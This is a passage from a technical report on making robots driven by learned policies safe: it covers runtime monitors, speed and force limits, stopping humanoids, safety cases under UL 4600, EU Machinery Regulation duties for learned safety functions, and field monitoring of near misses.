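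Gupta ran 450 simulated trials with the monitor and 450 without. Diffusion Policy and VQ-BeT pushed a block into place, and ACT passed a cube between two arms. Gupta calls all three policies VLA models, although none takes verbal instructions. The last two columns of the table show how well a signal separates failed trials from successful ones. A value of 1 means every failed trial scored higher than every successful one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

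| Policy | Successes without monitor | Successes with monitor | Speed violations | Speed violations as a sign of failure | Reversals as a sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 116 of 200 | 114 of 200 | 772 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| VQ-BeT | 113 of 200 | 109 of 200 | 1,847 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| ACT | 31 of 50 | 28 of 50 | 4,758 | 0.52 | 0.91 |

Speed violations predicted failure poorly. For Diffusion Policy, successful trials tended to have more of them, possibly because the robot moves faster when the policy is more certain. How often the robot reversed direction was a much better predictor, since an uncertain policy tends to move back and forth.

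A speed limit is meant to make collisions less severe, which it can do without predicting anything. Gupta confuses predicting failure with limiting harm when concluding that speed checks are a weak safety mechanism. Reversals predicted whether the policy would miss its goal, not whether it would hurt someone. Gupta also calculated them over whole trials, so the results don't show that an alarm based on reversals would come in time to stop the robot.

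Success fell slightly with the monitor in all three comparisons, though none of the drops was statistically significant. With 50 trials with the monitor and 50 without, the ACT result is compatible with anything from a drop of about 25 percentage points to a rise of 13. Gupta describes SafeContract as monitoring infrastructure rather than a safety guarantee, and notes that it can't recognise a smooth, ordinary-looking movement toward the wrong target.

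### Hazards that stay within the limits

Rated speed monitors have the same limitation. An arm carrying a knife or a pan of hot oil at 0.15 m/s can reach someone's hand without exceeding its speed limit. The force limits don't cover the knife either, since they assume a blunt surface. Distance monitoring protects against both hazards because it stops the arm before anyone can reach it.

A dropped load can do far more damage than the arm that carried it. An arm with an effective mass of 10 kg moving at 0.28 m/s has a kinetic energy of about 0.4 joules. A 5 kg casting that falls one metre lands with 49 joules, over a hundred times as much, and the speed monitor does not limit that energy. A safety stop can also cause the drop if the gripper opens when it loses power. The remedies are a gripper that stays closed without power and a layout in which nobody can stand or reach under the load.

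The policy can also misunderstand its task. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, warns that a VLA model that misreads an instruction or perceives an object that isn't there could send an arm into a worker's space. A scanner and a rated stop cover this case because the danger lies in where the arm goes, but they would not prevent a robot from filling a drinking glass with cleaning fluid. The survey also describes a study in which AI agents recognised hazards but failed to plan around them, so a model that can identify a danger may still fail to avoid it.

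Research filters could eventually cover some of these cases. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) notes that adding a new hazard to a filter typically means redesigning or retraining it, and investigates a learned filter that accepts safety rules in ordinary language. Adding a rule about knives would then be easy, but the filter could misinterpret the rule just as the policy could misinterpret its task.

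### Stopping a robot that has to balance

The standard stop chain ends by cutting power, which makes a two-legged robot fall. Ding and colleagues call this problem the *fail-passive gap*. They studied it with a Unitree G1 humanoid carrying small cubes between two stations in a 3 by 1.5 metre cell. When someone crosses a light curtain on the open side, a safety controller sends a stop signal over a wireless link, and the robot's balancing policy stops it while keeping it upright.

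Ding and colleagues can assess the light curtain and the safety controller with ordinary methods, but the humanoid has no counterpart to the two contactors. It relies instead on a chain of wireless reception, an ordinary onboard computer and a balancing policy, none of which has a known rate of dangerous failure. A stop therefore depends on learned or proprietary software when independence from it matters most to the safety case. For this reason, Ding and colleagues do not claim PL e for the whole system. They also exclude the robot's own lidar-based obstacle stop from the safety argument, because nobody has established its reliability.

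If the stop signal arrives while a walking robot has one foot in the air, the robot has to finish the step before it can stand still, and an abrupt halt could tip it over. The mechanical stop took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds, far longer than any other stage.

| Stage | Time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 |
| Input module | 4–10 |
| Safety controller | 15–40 |
| Wireless signal | 30–39, with a cut-off at 192 |
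| Reception on the robot | 5–20 |
| Robot comes to a standstill | 300–1,000 |

Ding and colleagues give a worst-case total of about 1.1 seconds, which matches the sum of the slowest typical values for each stage. But they explain that the certifiable bound for the wireless signal is its cut-off time, after which the robot stops by itself. Using that cut-off time of 192 milliseconds brings the total to 1.27 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 2.0 metres in that time, which is more than the width of the cell, and the robot may be walking toward them.

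They also interrupted the wireless link in four different ways, three times each, and the robot came to a stable standstill every time. With no falls in twelve trials, the 95% upper limit on the chance of a fall is 22%, so the trials show that the method can work but provide little evidence of its reliability. They discuss another approach, a learned monitor that estimates whether the robot can still stop safely and intervenes before it no longer can. The monitor may reduce the number of falls, but it provides a confidence score rather than a PFHd.

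Until a rated method exists, the most defensible safeguard is physical separation. People should stay farther from the robot than the distance it may travel before stopping plus the distance it could reach in a fall. A fence with an interlocked gate can enforce this without relying on the balancing policy.

### Can a learned component be the safety function?

Learned components could improve safety functions by detecting what conventional sensors can't. A scanner at leg height reacts to a trolley as it does to a person, and it can't detect an outstretched arm, so the worked separation distance of 1.86 metres included 0.85 metres to allow for one. A network that reliably detected hands could make cells smaller and prevent unnecessary stops. It might also recognise a knife, which no rated scanner does. The drafts of TS 22440 cover AI inside a safety function as one of three uses.

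Reliability is the main objection. If a network misses one approaching person in 10,000 and people approach three times an hour, it misses 3 × 10⁻⁴ approaches an hour, whereas a PL d function fails dangerously less than 10⁻⁶ times an hour. A miss by a working network doesn't count toward the PFHd because no component has failed, but it leaves the person equally unprotected. To get below 10⁻⁶ missed approaches an hour, the network would have to miss fewer than one person in 3 million, and showing this with 95% confidence would take about 9 million approaches without a miss.

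A second network helps less if it misses the same people as the first. Two independent networks that each miss one person in 10,000 would both miss only one in 100 million. But if the second network also misses 1% of the people the first one misses, perhaps because of unusual clothing, the pair misses one in a million, or 3 × 10⁻⁶ an hour. Siemens's reference calculation under IEC 62061 assumes that even in duplicated hardware, 10% of failures have a common cause. TR 5469 recommends diversity in training data, development teams, sensors and methods to reduce such shared errors, but the team still has to show how many remain.

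The errors are also hard to notice when they happen. TR 5469 warns that classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. It accepts statistical limits on a model's error rate only if the test data are sufficiently similar to the data the model receives in use. It also notes that established functional safety standards don't cover AI, and that some explicitly forbid it.

The objections are stronger at present, at least where the network would be the only protection. A learned detector can still help by acting before a conventional, safety-rated scanner. It could slow the arm when it detects an approaching hand, while the scanner remains responsible for the stop. If the network misses the hand, the scanner still provides the protection described in the safety claim. But the scanner's distance has to stay at its full value, so this arrangement can reduce the number of stops but not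 the size of the cell.

### What strict limits cost

Suppose a task involves three metres of hand movement and three seconds of gripping and releasing. At 1 m/s, the arm completes 600 tasks an hour. At 0.25 m/s, it completes 240. At 0.10 m/s, the worst-case limit for a Franka arm near someone's face, it completes 109. Few factories would buy a robot if a speed limit cut its output by four fifths.

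Most of this loss is avoidable if people are rarely near the robot. If someone is close 5% of the time and a rated scanner imposes the 0.10 m/s limit only then, average output is about 575 tasks an hour, a loss of 4%. The scanner has to switch the limit on and off, because the safety function would no longer be separate from the policy if the policy could set its own speed limit.

Limits also affect how well the policy performs its task. On SafeLIBERO's long tasks with full movement, AEGIS raised the share of trials without a collision from 16.5% to 59.8%, but success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observed that corrections could push the arm into positions rare in the training data, such as unusually high ones, from which the policy didn't always recover. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) addresses this problem by collecting more varied demonstrations, so that the policy is trained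 on more of the situations a filter may put it in. According to TR 5469, if a limit is very restrictive, the system's behaviour mimics the limiter and the benefit of the learned component disappears.

A team should therefore record demonstrations at speeds the limiter allows and keep the limiter on in every trial that supports the safety claim. A policy tested without the limiter may behave differently once the limiter is installed. The team should also record the number of corrections and stops in each trial, because the success rate alone does not show how much the policy depends on the limiter to succeed.

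## Stating the claim and keeping it valid after release

If a supplier sums up a packing robot's tests as "99% success, zero collisions", a buyer can't check that claim or tell when it has stopped being true. Suppose the figures come from 400 trials in an empty laboratory, 396 of them successful. Even with no collisions, the 95% upper limit on the collision rate is 0.75% per trial, or more than two collisions an hour at 300 trials an hour. The 1% failure rate also matters for safety, because about three trials an hour would fail and each failure may bring a worker to the station to pick up a fallen box.

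### A claim about one hazard

A checkable claim includes the operating conditions, the hazard, the limit and its source, the measured rate with its bound, the exposure, the safety function it relies on and the events that would require withdrawing it. The table gives an example for one hazard at the packing station, using invented numbers. The last column lists what the supplier still lacks, because it has only the 400 laboratory trials.

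| Part of the claim | What the supplier wants to claim | Evidence still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Policy version 3.2, on a named arm and gripper, packs sealed boxes of up to 2 kg at one station with trained adult staff | Trials at the station, with its lighting and its full range of boxes |
| Hazard | The arm presses a worker's hand against a carton or the table | A risk assessment that includes jams, cleaning and shift changes |
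| Limit and source | 140 N, the ISO 10218-2 limit for a sustained press on the hand | Force and pressure measurements wherever the arm could trap a hand |
| Measured rate and bound | No force above 140 N in 3,000 trials with an instrumented dummy hand in reach, so at most 0.1% of trials at 95% confidence | All 3,000 trials |
| Exposure | A person is in reach 5% of the time, and the robot then runs at 100 trials an hour | Several weeks of scanner recordings; the robot's real pace at reduced speed |
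| Safety function | A scanner and a rated speed monitor (PL d) hold the arm to 0.16 m/s while anyone is in reach | PFHd calculation; measured reaction time; the highest stop rate the policy causes |
| Withdrawal | Any contact above 140 N, people in reach more than 5% of the time, a fault in the scanner or monitor, or a change of policy, gripper, boxes or station | Logs that would reveal each of these events |

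In an average hour, the robot completes five trials with a person in reach, so the limit is 5 × 0.001 = 0.005 excessive contacts an hour. Once the supplier has all the missing evidence, it could write:

*With 95% confidence, policy version 3.2 presses a worker's hand with more than 140 N less than once in 200 hours of operation at this station, provided that the speed monitor works and people are in reach no more than 5% of the time.*

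This allows up to ten such contacts in a working year of 2,000 hours, and a careful buyer might refuse it. The buyer could ask for a rated limit on the arm's sustained pushing force, which the speed monitor doesn't control. That would probably strengthen the claim more than a few hundred extra trials. Dropped boxes and other hazards each need a separate claim.

### Safety cases and UL 4600

Someone also has to show that the separate claims, taken together, mean the robot is safe. A *safety case* does this with a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular application in a specified environment (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023).

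For the packing station, the top claim might be that the robot exposes workers to an acceptably low risk. That claim depends on three others: the team has found the important hazards, has controlled each one, and will notice if conditions change. The risk assessment, force measurements, PFHd calculation, trials and logs support these claims. A critic can then question a specific step in the argument, for example by asking why a bare dummy hand should represent a hand in a grey glove. Someone outside the project should do this before release, because the people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed.

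UL 4600 is an American standard for such arguments. Its third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers the principles, techniques and life-cycle processes for building and evaluating them. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, it provides criteria for assessing a safety case but doesn't prescribe what the case looks like. It includes long lists of prompts, or topics for the team to consider. Under the scope clause, reproduced in UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, the requirements are "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", and design teams are expected to add their own items. Conformity is therefore evidence that the argument is well built, but the team still has to find its own limits and failure rates.

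A training outline from UL lists maintenance and *safety performance indicators* among the standard's topics. A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, used to check whether a claim in the safety case still holds. For the packing robot, one indicator is the share of time that people spend within its reach, with a threshold of 5%.

UL 4600 only partly suits a robot arm. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), offered a general framework. Its example was light road vehicles, and there was no specific attempt to provide extensive prompts for other uses. The 2023 scope clause still refers to vehicles and "the dynamic driving task", although UL Standards & Engagement says the standard also covers other products that work without human supervision.

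Cars and robot arms also differ in what their safety depends on. Nobody can clear pedestrians from a city street, so an automated car relies heavily on its driving software. A factory can put an arm behind a scanner and base much of the safety argument on a conventional stop. Power and force limiting also permits some contact with people, so an arm needs prompts about body regions, trapping and sharp tools, which a list written for cars is unlikely to include. The standard is also written for normal operation without human supervision, but packing stations often have staff who watch the robot and clear jams.

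Even for cars, engineers combine UL 4600 with more specific standards, as in *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026). A robot team could similarly take the structure and life-cycle topics from UL 4600 and the hazards and limits from ISO 12100 and ISO 10218. The team should call the result a safety case and claim conformity with UL 4600 only if an assessor agrees that the standard applies.

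### EU rules for learned safety functions

A safety case is voluntary for most robot makers, but compliance with machinery law is mandatory. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. Its strictest assessment route covers safety components and embedded systems that perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A *notified body*, an independent organisation authorised to assess products, must examine either the design, the manufacturer's whole quality system or each unit. The manufacturer's own declaration of conformity isn't enough. Draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026) confirm that the notified body's involvement is obligatory.

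A network that recognises hands and triggers the protective stop could fall under this rule. A VLA model behind a rated scanner would not, because the scanner and its stop provide the safety function. Industrial robots as such aren't on the Regulation's list of machines that need special assessment, so their manufacturers can normally assess them in-house. When a learned safety system is embedded in a machine, the notified body assesses only that system, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026).

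The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a network with fixed parameters. The word's ordinary meaning and the Regulation's references to a "learning phase" and an "intended evolution" of behaviour suggest that a network has to keep changing after release. The purpose of the rule supports a broader reading, because an assessor can't inspect a trained network line by line even if it has stopped learning.

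The European Commission's guide to the Regulation may settle the question, but its editorial group had not fully approved the draft text on AI safety functions as of October 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The Commission's guide also won't be legally binding. A manufacturer that wants to use a fixed network in a safety function should therefore consult a notified body before finalizing the design.

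Several requirements on control systems also affect learned policies:

- The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
- A machine with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its "defined task and movement space", and it must be possible to correct it at all times.
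- In such a machine, software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must provide for keeping the data for one year.
- The control system must keep a log of interventions and of uploaded safety software versions for five years after each upload.

The rule about a defined task would legally require a manufacturer whose VLA model counts as self-evolving to state the operating conditions. The two kinds of log exist only to show authorities that the machine conforms, so a team that wants to estimate an injury rate also needs its own records.

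### The July 2026 amendment

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, changed how the European Union regulates AI in machinery. High-risk AI systems in machinery previously had to meet the AI Act's detailed requirements directly. The Commission must instead add those requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts (rules it adopts under powers in that Regulation) that apply by 2 August 2028. These acts must reflect the AI Act's provisions on matters such as quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until the Machinery Regulation has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on harmonised standards for the AI Act.

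Writing on behalf of European trade unions, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that this leaves workers' protection unsettled. They point out that a standard can explain how to meet a legal duty but can't create one. EUROGIP, in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), says the aim is to reorganise the duties, not remove them, and agrees that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

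"Limbo" overstates the gap, though the concern about content is reasonable. The Machinery Regulation's rules on control systems and notified bodies still apply from January 2027. The same amendment makes the high-risk AI rules apply from 2 August 2028 to products that remain directly under the AI Act, so machinery will get equivalent AI rules later than those products only if the Commission misses its deadline. Some guidance, including a notified bodies' sheet on AI Act checks, predates the change, so manufacturers should check the date of any guidance they use.

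### Does retraining count as a substantial modification?

Anyone who makes a *substantial modification* to a machine in the course of business takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine, including a new conformity assessment. The old Directive gave little guidance on which changes qualified, as the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* notes. The new Regulation sets four conditions, all of which must hold:

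1. Someone changes the machine, physically or digitally, after its sale or first use.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
3. The change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
4. The machine then needs either new guards or protective devices that require changes to the existing safety control system, or extra measures for its stability or strength.

Retraining is a digital change, so it can qualify, but the other conditions will often exclude it. Three versions of the packing robot show how:

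| Change by the robot's owner | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Retrains the policy on boxes of a new colour, with the same risks and safeguards | Not substantial, because the risk hasn't increased |
| Retrains it to work faster, which causes more collisions that the existing scanner and monitor can handle | Probably not substantial, because the machine needs no new safeguard |
| Retrains it to pack kitchen knives, which requires a light curtain and new stop logic | Substantial if the manufacturer had not planned for it |

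Leaving out the light curtain doesn't change the third result, because the legal test depends on what the new risk requires, whether or not the owner installs it. The test doesn't determine whether the old evidence still holds. In the second case, the new policy needs fresh trials even though the owner may owe no new conformity assessment.

The manufacturer's own planned updates don't count as substantial modifications, but the manufacturer remains responsible for the machine's conformity. The threshold is lower for importers and distributors, who take on the manufacturer's duties if they modify a product already on the market in a way that might affect its compliance. A distributor that loads its own retrained policy may therefore take on those duties even if it adds no guard.

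Official guidance on substantial modification is also late. In April 2026, the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) described slow progress on the topic, and none of the four chapters the Commission had released by November covers it. FME's *Transformation of machinery* (2024), a Dutch industry brochure, stresses risk assessment and thorough documentation. For a retrained policy, that means recording whether the update meets each of the four conditions before installing it.

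The United States has no equivalent of the EU's conformity assessment for industrial robots, and federal law mainly regulates employers. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires them to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The general machine-guarding rule, 29 CFR 1910.212, requires them to protect workers from hazards such as moving parts. Neither defines when a retrained policy needs a new risk assessment, so employers have to decide.

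### Which tests to repeat after a change

Whatever the law requires, the team has to work out which evidence a change has invalidated. The table gives a starting point for a robot with an independent safety function.

| Change | Evidence that usually survives | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Policy or its software | PFHd of the scanner and monitor, if the stop rate stays within the assumed maximum; worst-case force measurements | All random trials behind the violation rate; scenes that caused earlier failures; number of stops and limiter corrections |
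| Gripper | PFHd of the scanner and monitor | Effective mass, contact area, force and pressure; stopping distance; drops on power loss; trials of the policy |
| Object | Force and stopping tests, if the object is no heavier, larger or sharper than those tested | Risk assessment; grip and drop tests; trials with the new object |
| Site | PFHd, if the new site has similar temperatures, dust and stop rates | Risk assessment; trapping points; separation distance; exposure; trials in the new lighting and layout |

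Repeating the packing robot's 3,000 trials takes 30 hours at 100 trials an hour. A team that retrains every week would spend most of each working week testing, so it makes sense to group improvements into fewer releases. The team should also keep the previous version ready to reinstall, since its test results remain valid as long as nothing else has changed.

### Updating the limit with field data

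Once the robot is in service, the team needs a count of events and the hours in which they could have happened. A useful log contains:

- the policy version, gripper, site and type of object
- hours of operation, hours with a person in reach, and the number of trials in each
- every contact, with its peak force and duration
- every protective stop, limiter correction and operator intervention
- near misses, under a definition fixed before release

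In 2,000 hours, the packing robot completes about 10,000 trials with a person in reach. The team can add these to the 3,000 release trials if the policy and conditions match. If none of the new trials produces a contact above 140 N, the upper limit on the rate of such contacts falls from 0.1% to 0.023% per trial, or one in about 870 hours. If one trial does, the limit is one in about 550 hours.

Workers' hands have no sensors, so the robot has to estimate forces from its joint torques to catch every excessive contact. The team should first compare those estimates with the dummy hand's readings. The team should also set the review dates in advance, so that it can't stop at a convenient moment.

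The numerical limit would rise back above 0.1% only after seven excessive contacts in the 13,000 trials, which is too slow for it to serve as the only warning. The claim therefore lists any contact above 140 N as a reason for withdrawal. After the first such contact, the team should stop using the policy near people until it has found the cause and, if it changed the policy, tested the new version.

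### Alarm levels for drift

Near misses can reveal a gradual change before anyone gets hurt. Suppose the packing robot had 40 near misses in its first ten weeks, or four a week. If they occur independently at a constant rate μ, the *Poisson distribution* gives the chance of exactly k in a week:

P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

| Near misses in a week | Chance at the normal rate of four | Response |
|---|---|---|
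| 0 | 1.8% | Check the sensors and whether anyone has bypassed the scanner |
| 8 or more | 5.1% | Review the recordings |
| 10 or more | 0.8% | Keep people out of reach until the team has found the cause |

The upper alarm would go off by chance about once in 120 weeks on one robot, but about once every two and a half weeks somewhere in a fleet of 50. It is also slow to detect moderate changes. If the true rate doubled to eight a week, the alarm would have only a 28% chance of going off in a given week. A lower alarm level would detect the change sooner but produce more false alarms, which operators may learn to ignore.

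Common events give faster warnings than rare ones. The packing robot fails about 24 times in an eight-hour shift, so if a worn gripper pad doubled that rate, the change would probably show within a day. A sudden rise in failures is a good reason to inspect the robot and look at its near misses.

One jam can cause several near misses in a few minutes, so the team should count near misses from the same jam as one incident. It should also divide the count by the hours with a person in reach, because more exposure raises the count even if the policy hasn't changed. Once people are in reach more than 5% of the time, the claim no longer holds, whatever the near-miss rate.
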